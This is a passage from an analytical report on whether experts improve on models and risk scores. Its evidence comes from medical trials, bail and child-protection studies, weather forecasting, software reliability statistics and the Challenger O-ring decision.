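When cases are divided between a model and an expert, the expert may draw conclusions from the fact that a case was passed to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld its less certain predictions. Clinicians who knew that the system had withheld a prediction missed more patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did. The effect appeared only among clinicians who were new to AI, so experience may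 remove it.

### Better forecasts, same care: the SUPPORT trial

Even a doctor who understands a forecast may not act differently. The classic example is SUPPORT, a study of 9,105 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals. It measured both the accuracy of combined forecasts and the effect of giving forecasts to doctors. Almost half of the patients died within six months, so the study had many deaths to analyse.

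Knaus and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, fitted a survival model to the first 4,301 patients. In later patients, the model had an AUC of 0.78 for six-month survival and ranked patients about as well as their own physicians did. Combining its forecasts with the physicians' estimates raised the AUC to 0.82. In theory, such a gain is expected when two similarly accurate sources make different errors.

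*A Controlled Trial to Improve Care for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (1995) reports the second phase of SUPPORT, a controlled trial with 4,804 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received the model's forecasts of survival and disability. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about the patient's wishes, the likely outcome and pain control.

None of the trial's five target outcomes improved. Physicians did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier, and their knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation did not clearly improve. Patients in the intervention group spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before they died as those in the control group, with an adjusted ratio of 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07). They reported no less pain, and the hospitals used no fewer resources. In the intervention group, 40% of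 patients had discussed resuscitation with their physician, compared with 37% in the control group.

The trial did not measure whether physicians' own estimates improved, so it does not show that the forecasts were useless as forecasts. Physicians also received the model's forecast alone, not the more accurate combination of that forecast and their own. The nurse's work failed to change these outcomes too, so the obstacle was probably something other than the forecasts, perhaps hospital routine or reluctance to talk about death. The trial did not require anyone to act differently when the forecast crossed a particular level. A better estimate could likewise fail to change decisions at a safety gate with no agreed limit on risk.

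### Rebuilding the procedure around the model

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, tested the use of an AI system's risk score to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the intervention group, the system first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

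The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of the two procedures. Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues reported two years of follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The follow-up counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these are cancers the screening missed.

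| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new procedure also needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. The model added to expert judgement across the programme as a whole.

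The evidence that AI reduces missed cancers is weaker than the rise in detection suggests. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did, but it did not show that the procedure was better. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers may be slow-growing and would have surfaced later, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

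MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show synergy. It also cannot separate the effect of the score on the radiologists' judgement from the effect of shifting their time towards the riskiest examinations. But unlike the chest X-ray experiment, it compared complete procedures in real patients and counted the cancers that occurred. Such a trial would be even harder to run for rarer harms, since MASAI needed over 100,000 women to collect 175 interval cancers.

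### Who estimates first, and who combines

A small experiment seems to count against the precaution of making an estimate before looking at a model, which is meant to keep people from being swayed by it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had teams of three forecast events on which people were betting at Polymarket. Some teams could use a language model and others could not, but everyone entered their own probabilities. Ming then sorted the people with a language model into three styles, according to how they had worked. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always saying 50% scores 25.

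| Forecasters | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Language models alone (average of four) | – | 5.5 |

The Validators did worse than people working alone, and worse than someone who always said 50%. Judging by Ming's notes, they seem to have used the model to support what they already thought. But there were only nine Validators, and the confidence interval for their score runs from 20.6 to 42.7. They also chose their own way of working, so people with poor guesses may have been more likely to look for confirmation. Ming calls the comparison between styles descriptive and plans a larger replication.

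Comparing everyone who had a language model with everyone who did not avoids the sorting. The 42 people with a model scored 13.6 on average (calculated from Ming's averages), hardly better than the 14.7 of those without one, although the models alone scored 5.5. The data may also contain an error, because Ming excluded one participant with a Brier score of −0.005, which cannot be negative because it is a mean of squares.

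The radiology experiment gives better evidence on whether experts should make their own estimate before seeing the model's. In one of its three designs, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the algorithm's output and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of the readings. The estimated weights of 0.88 and 0.26 come partly from these radiologists, so there is little reason to think that writing down an estimate first leads people to combine it well with a model's.

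An estimate that an expert makes before seeing the model's output is still valuable, because a formula can then combine the two, so the expert doesn't have to do it from memory. Once she has seen the output, her estimate contains some of it, and nobody can fully separate them. For this reason, the language models in Tiwari and colleagues' study added about half as much value to the existing forecast when they had already seen it. Keeping a record of separate estimates also lets an analyst calculate how correlated their errors are and how best to weight them. In both the radiology experiment and SUPPORT, a formula that combined such estimates with the model's output was more accurate than either source alone.

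A rule can also divide the work between the person and the model in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tested this. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI system classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than the person, and the person classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists gave feedback on the features of each patient that an AI system used, and the system then made the assessment. Its accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. This resembles Dawes's advice that people should make the observations and a formula should combine them. In the third, on writing summaries, dividing the work gave worse results than people working alone. In the 2026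 follow-up, experiments that divided the work also showed more synergy than those that did not, but they may have differed in other ways.

A market is another way to combine forecasts by rule. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people and trained algorithms trade contracts on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The final price served as the joint forecast. These mixed markets matched or beat markets of algorithms alone in four of six fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five studies, so one surprising result could change its ranking. The human traders also saw a price that already reflected the algorithms' trades, so their views were not independent.

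MASAI shows that a procedure can work even if the experts see the model's output before they decide. But if a board wants to know what its experts add, it is safer if each expert records a probability before seeing the model's, and a formula agreed in advance combines the two. The experts can then see the result and override it for a stated reason, such as a crack that the model has no input for. None of these experiments tested that full sequence at a safety gate. The formula needs weights, which SUPPORT could estimate from thousands of patients. A board with few recorded failures would have to choose the weights by judgement or use a plain average.

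## Field evidence from courts, child protection and weather warnings

Experimenters usually choose cases whose answers are already known, but courts and child-protection agencies can't. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime before trial only if it releases the defendant. The decisions under study therefore determine which outcomes are recorded, which statisticians call the selective-labels problem.

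The missing outcomes can make either the judge or the model look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores, and 20 of them would commit a crime if a judge released them all. The judge releases 80 and detains 20. An analyst wants to know what would happen under a rule that releases everyone with a low score, but can see only what the 80 did. The table shows two invented versions of this judge.

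| | Judge detains the right people | Judge detains the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by the 80 released | 8 | 18 |
| Crimes the 20 detained would have committed | 12 | 2 |
| Crime rate the analyst sees | 10% | 22.5% |
| Crime rate if all 100 went free | 20% | 20% |

The first judge noticed danger signs that the score leaves out. The analyst never sees the 12 crimes she prevented, so the rule looks twice as safe as it is. The second judge detained mostly harmless people, which makes the rule look worse than it is. An analyst can also overrate a judge by counting every detention as a crime prevented, since a judge who detained everybody would then have a perfect record.

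### Randomising what the judge sees

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without a deposit or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to rate separately the risks that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

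The trial allows a fair comparison of the judge with and without the score, even though nobody knows how people who got cash bail would have behaved without it. Suppose there are 1,000 arrests in each group, and N people in each would commit no crime if released. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 620 with it, the number who get cash bail needlessly falls from N − 600 to N − 620. That is about 20 fewer people, whatever N is. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits a crime, can be counted directly from the records.

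No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have done. Only cases where the judge and the recommendation disagreed affect the comparison between the judges and the score. The researchers could tell from the record who was right when the recommendation was cash bail and the judge released the person, but when the recommendation was release and the judge set bail, they had to allow for both possibilities. Most disagreements were of the first kind, so the range is fairly narrow.

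The judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, needless bail or releases followed by a new crime. Following the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Decisions by Llama 3, an open language model from Meta that received the same inputs, were also harsher than the judge's.

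The judge alone is clearly better than the score if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data don't show which is better. At most safety gates, a missed harm is worse than a needless precaution, often by a wide margin, so those gates fall in this inconclusive range.

The results also call for caution because the trial followed one judge and the analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect, with hints that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the wider literature, Dyevre (2026) similarly finds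 that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The design is still useful outside the courts. An organisation that makes many similar decisions could test whether a model helps its experts by randomising whether they see the model's output, while leaving every decision to the experts.

### Which judges' overrides beat the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. All the judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% of recommendations overall.

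A judge may override a score because she thinks it is wrong about the defendant, or because she would like to release more people than its designers would. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked how many released defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 83% with the lowest scores.

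This is subject to the selective labels problem, because some of those low scorers were in jail and their conduct on release could not be observed. Angelova and colleagues addressed it by relying on the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge more or less at random. As an invented example, suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate that about 16% of the whole group would misbehave. The extension is short when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group.

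On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

Because these judges could all see the score, this is a test of synergy, and only about one judge in ten passed it. The study can't show whether the score improved the other judges' decisions.

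The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the score about as often, in similar cases, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions from the information that the score used, as Goldberg had done with clinical psychologists. The less successful judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The successful judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they knew something relevant that wasn't among the inputs. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a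 serious violent offence while on release.

Meehl wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they think they have spotted a broken leg, and this study comes close to doing so. But the count depends on the extrapolation. If Angelova and colleagues had not used the chance assignment of judges, and had allowed for every possibility about the detained defendants, their estimate of the share of judges who did worse than the score would have ranged from 0% to 98%. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so a court couldn't use them to decide whose overrides to allow.

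In the two court studies, the Dane County judge made fewer needless bail decisions than the score would have, but most of the city judges did worse than their score. Part of the difference arises because the Dane County study used the score's own fixed cut-off, which was harsher than the judge's, whereas Angelova and colleagues set the score to release defendants at each judge's own rate. The Dane County judge might also have ranked among the city's best, but no study has compared them.

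### When the score was wrong

Overrides matter most when the model is wrong, and a fault in the scoring tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study them in that situation. Screeners at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the predicted risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

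It later turned out that the software had been reading some records as zeros. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The higher rate seems to have been justified, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. Screeners also resisted some false alarms, investigating 57% of the cases that had the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. At lower displayed scores, however, they showed no clear tendency to discount scores that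 were too high.

Even so, the screeners may not have been able to tell when a score was wrong. Suppose two families both had a displayed score of 13, but the second should have had a 19. The second family has a worse history, which the screeners could still look up. A screener who read the file and gave the score only some weight would be more likely to investigate the second family, even without suspecting that the score was wrong. This may not matter much in practice, since the screeners guarded against bad inputs either way, but they could do so only because they had the original records as well as the score.

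The screeners had also learnt the job before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that both the records and this experience helped, but they couldn't vary either, and they leave open whether people who start work with the score would do as well. Because the comparison uses the model's own corrected output as its standard, it shows that screeners compensated for a software fault, but not whether they could correct a model that is working as designed.

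### Two trials in child protection

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar score in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be taken into care within two years. The score was based on several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, but not on the report that had just come in. It had an AUC of 0.76. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it.

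Grimon and Mills avoided much of the selective-labels problem by using statewide hospital records, which exist for children whether or not anyone investigates their families. Among the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year, those whose teams could see the score went on to have about 15 injury-related admissions per 100 children, compared with 21 among those whose teams could not. That is a fall of 29%, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 51%, based on the published standard error. The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell from 1.6% to about 0.5%. Three other outcomes, including diagnoses of maltreatment, moved in the same direction, but this could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills decided to analyse the first-year children separately after they had registered their plan, but they report similar results for the full sample.

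This is the clearest sign of augmentation in any of these field studies. Yet the teams did not investigate more children overall, or more of the children with high scores. (An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high scorers, but it disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose teams had never looked at the score.) It is therefore hard to see at first how the score could have helped.

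The teams probably chose better among children with similar scores. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, although this difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Investigators, who hadn't normally seen the scores themselves, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores and 6% in the group without. Most of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

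Grimon and Mills think that a summary of the family's history freed the teams to concentrate on the new report. Notes from meetings with a score mentioned siblings, custody and timing slightly more often. This is weaker evidence than the hospital data, because two automated searches of the notes found no pattern and the result comes from word lists that Grimon and Mills drew up afterwards to fit their theory. They also can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded the teams to think about the family's past. The same thing could have happened in Allegheny County. Once the tool arrived, screeners there began to investigate more of the families whose correct scores were high, but at about the same rate whether the displayed score was right or far too low.

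The law did not allow a group in which the score made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills calculated how a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores might have done. They made assumptions that favoured the rule, such as that no child would have been harmed by losing an investigation that the teams had ordered. Even so, the teams with the score did at least about as well as the rule, though the difference was too uncertain to establish synergy.

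In a newer trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score in 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or enter foster care, little changed for the others, and there were fewer new reports of maltreatment. New reports are a less direct measure than hospital admissions, because a child who has moved to a foster home is no longer in the household that people were reporting. Still, two randomised trials in different agencies have now found that experts did better with a score than without one. The improvement came from following the score more closely in this trial, and apparently from thinking harder about what the score left out in the earlier one.

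### Weather warnings

Selective labels are not a problem in weather forecasting, at least for storms. A warning may lead people to evacuate a stretch of coast, but it doesn't change the hurricane's path, which is known within days.

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. After the season, it publishes its forecast errors beside those of the computer models for the same storms and times. The forecasters look at the models' output before they issue a forecast, so these records compare experts who have models with models alone. They can show whether the forecasters improve on the models, but not how well the forecasters would do without them.

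Forecasters have added little accuracy to the best model-based forecasts of storm tracks. The official forecast usually beats most individual models, but for years it has been about as accurate as the best consensus forecasts, which combine the tracks from several models. Some consensus forecasts are plain averages, and others weight each model by its past errors. Official track forecasts have become far more accurate since the 1990s, mostly because of better models and observations.

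In the 2025 Atlantic season, an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind had smaller average track errors than the official forecast in early comparisons, even though the forecasters could see its output. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where the AI outperformed people working alone. The forecasters' judgement may still have been sound, because the model was new and they had little record from which to decide how far to trust it. The season is also a small sample, with only 13 named storms, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction.

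Besides a good track forecast, a warning requires someone to decide which coast to evacuate. Track errors don't measure how well forecasters make that decision.

Avalanche forecasts are harder to check because nobody can measure the danger level directly. Avalanche services rate a region's danger on a five-level scale, based on how easily the snow gives way, how common the weak spots are and how large the avalanches could be. Services generally compare the forecast with how observers in the mountains rated the danger that day, so the standard is another expert's opinion, as in the chest X-ray experiment. Counting accidents instead would bring back a version of selective labels, since a good warning keeps people off slopes where they would have set off an avalanche.

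Swiss researchers have fitted models to forecasters' past danger ratings, so the models learn to reproduce the forecasters' judgement, though they may apply it more consistently. If a model and a forecaster disagree, a later rating by a colleague with the same training is weak evidence about which was right.

### Information, feedback and incentives

The best-supported explanation for why experts add something in one setting and not in another is that they sometimes have information the model lacks. The city judges who beat the score also beat a model of their own decisions. The Allegheny screeners could read records that the software had misread, and the Colorado teams had the new report, which the score didn't use. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, have few facts about a storm's path that the models don't already use. But the 90% of city judges who did worse than the score had the same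 reports as the 10% who did better, so having extra information isn't enough. None of these studies randomly varied what the experts knew, so even this explanation rests on comparisons between people and places that differ in other ways.

Differences in feedback don't readily explain these results. Hurricane forecasters get fast and complete feedback, which should make them good at judging when to depart from a model, yet they do no better than a consensus of models. The Colorado teams rarely learn what happened to a child they decided not to investigate, but they still improved, and Grimon and Mills found no sign that they learnt from the score as the trial went on. Quick feedback may help the people who build models at least as much as the people who use them, but no study has tested this by changing the speed of feedback while keeping the rest of the job the same.

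There is direct evidence that incentives affect how often judges follow a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. This may be because judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if a formula recommended it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after.

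Misconduct rates hardly changed during those weeks. Public pressure made the judges follow the score more often but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. A safety board whose members expect blame for an accident could likewise follow a model whenever doing so would protect them. How often experts agree with a model is therefore a poor measure of whether it helps them.

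## Engineering records: launch and reactor decisions with few past failures

Engineers who approve a launch or license a reactor usually have few or no past failures to count, unlike courts and child-protection agencies. The engineers supplement this limited record with component tests, physical reasoning and judgement, often through probabilistic risk assessment. This method estimates how often an accident will happen by splitting it into component events and giving each a probability.

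### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, and e⁻³ is almost exactly 5%, so the limit is about 3/n. This is why section one says that showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same rate takes about 47,000 trials.

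The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch in January 1986. With no losses in 24 flights, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the loss rate is 11.7%, so a rate of one loss in nine flights was still consistent with the record. The limit applies only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's launch was much colder than any of them.

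The gap between what a safety case requires and what tests can show is widest for software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The requirement is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Testing cannot practically show that software meets it. If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, they should put the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing,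 or about 114,000 years on one machine.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing gains in reliability, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times the estimate at that point by the 130th. A good track record helps only a little. If a development method has met its target on all ten earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, it still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing on the next.

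Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method available at the time could validate extreme reliability in complex software before the software had been in use for a long time. They suggest designing the whole system so that it doesn't depend on software that reliable, and cite British nuclear guidelines that ruled out claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

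Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message still valid. Faster computers allow far more simulated tests, but the main doubt then is whether the test equipment itself is right. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, since the level of dependability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands for the Sizewell B reactor's protection system to 1 in a billion for that of a proposed new British reactor.

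### Adding an expert's belief to the tests

An expert may have good reasons to trust a design before anyone tests it, and Bayes' theorem can combine that belief with the test results. But this requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few experts can defend that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), needs only one or two statements from the expert. The analyst then uses the set of probabilities that fits those statements and gives the least favourable conclusion.

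Suppose an expert has confidence θ that a system's failure rate is no higher than ε, and the safety claim is that the rate is no higher than a less demanding limit, b. The least favourable assumption puts all of the expert's confidence at exactly ε, where a clean record is as unlikely as her statement allows. It puts all of her doubt just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n tests without failure, the confidence in the claim is then at least

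θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The table shows how many clean tests it takes to reach 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

| Expert's confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 21,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The expert's belief can save a lot of testing, but only if it concerns a stricter limit on the failure rate than the one being claimed. Suppose the claim is a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and she says only that she is 90% confident in it. No number of tests without a failure can then raise the guaranteed confidence above 90%, because the remaining 10% of her belief could all lie on rates just above the limit, which tests can barely distinguish from rates just below it.

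The saving also depends on her confidence being justified. If she says 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, 8,300 tests without a failure guarantee a confidence of only 68%, not 95%. With no failures on record, she has no way to detect her mistake from the test results. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that an observer who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure must already have been almost that confident before the test.

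### When two arguments share an assumption

A safety team can also support one claim with two lines of evidence, such as a long series of tests and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Engineers call this a two-legged argument. If each leg leaves 5% doubt and the reasons for doubt are independent, the chance that both legs are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

But the test designers and the mathematicians may have worked from the same specification. Suppose that specification has a 4% chance of leaving out a dangerous situation, and each leg has about a 1% chance of being wrong for some other reason. Each leg alone leaves about 5% doubt, and the two together leave about 4%. If the whole 5% came from shared assumptions, the second leg would remove none of it.

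In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled an idealised safety case with two legs, or lines of argument. In a fairly plausible example, the second leg reduced the doubt left by the first to a third, a much smaller reduction than independence would imply. In some cases, a second leg that supported the claim lowered overall confidence because it cast doubt on an assumption behind the first. They took no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

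The same problem affects backup systems, even when the people who build them never communicate. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and each program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures fell on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails one time in ten, both would fail on 1 input in 10,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that there is clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

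For the same reason, agreement between an expert and a risk model is weak evidence if both rely on the same test report.

### The evening before Challenger

Challenger's two booster rockets were built in segments that met at six field joints. Each joint had a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring to keep hot gas in. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learnt that the next morning's launch would be unusually cold. The forecast implied a joint temperature of about 31°F (−1°C), compared with 53°F (12°C) at the coldest earlier launch.

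According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the engineers faxed NASA charts on earlier O-ring damage, small-scale tests and ground firings of the motors, and discussed them in a teleconference that evening. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described bench tests in which an O-ring could not stay in contact with the metal parts as the joint opened under pressure. Thiokol first recommended not launching below 53°F. After NASA managers questioned this, Thiokol's managers talked privately and the company reversed its recommendation.

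The argument over whether to launch Challenger centred on two earlier flights. Hot gas had got past primary O-rings on the coldest flight, but also on one at 75°F, so warm weather did not guarantee that the seals would hold. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", but that some of them suggested cold made the seals less reliable, and that the forecast temperature was far outside the company's experience.

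*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, describes data that played an important part in the discussion before the Challenger launch. Plotted against temperature, the seven flights with heat damage or soot in the field joints form a rough U shape, with no clear trend. The participants left out the flights without damage because they thought these gave no information about the effect of temperature.

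| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage or soot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had no effect, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest of the 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage. The missing flights therefore contained most of the evidence. Cherry also asks whether people would have seen the trend if the 75°F flight had damaged one O-ring instead of two, since the right side of the U depends heavily on that flight.

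Averages over the whole record also hid the effect. According to a NASA chart, 6 of 171 field joints had some erosion of the primary O-ring, and all of them had sealed. That 3.5% rate comes mostly from warm conditions.

### A regression that had to extrapolate

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used all 23 flights with recovered boosters to estimate how the chance of O-ring damage depends on temperature. They then estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

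The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, part of a review of shuttle safety after the accident, goes through a similar calculation step by step. It begins with a logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of an event changes in a straight line with the input. For temperature t in degrees Fahrenheit and the pressure that NASA was then using to check for leaks,

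log(odds of erosion in a joint) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

The calculation gives a 13% probability of erosion at 60°F and 95% at 31°F. Erosion alone does not destroy a shuttle, so the calculation also includes the later steps that would lead to its destruction.

| Step in one joint at 31°F | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Primary O-ring erodes | 0.95 | Regression on 23 flights |
| Hot gas gets past it | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded O-rings |
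| Secondary O-ring also erodes | 0.29 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| Secondary O-ring fails | Unknown | No failures on record |

The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to 0.079. The fourth step had never happened, so its probability had to come from engineering judgement. If that probability is one in four, the risk is 2% for each joint and about 11% for the flight, which depends on six joints. If it is one in 20, the risk for the flight is about 2%, and if the fourth step is certain, the risk is 39%. The first three probabilities come from a fitted model, but the fourth, elicited from engineers, has the largest effect on the answer.

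The first step is also less certain than it looks. Lavine argued in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991) that the estimate at 31°F depends on the chosen curve, because no shuttle had flown anywhere near that temperature. At 53°F, two of the six joints had eroded. If erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls, each joint's chance of eroding at 31°F is at least about a third, but the flight data fit any value from a third to 100% equally well. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz also call the extrapolation enormous in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (2008).

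But the decision depended less on the exact risk than on how much a delay would reduce it. If the last step has a one in four chance, replacing 95% with Lavine's lower value of a third lowers the risk at 31°F from 11% to about 4%. The same calculation gives about 1.6% at 60°F. So even with Lavine's lower value, launching in the cold made sense only if a short delay was at least 2.5% as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

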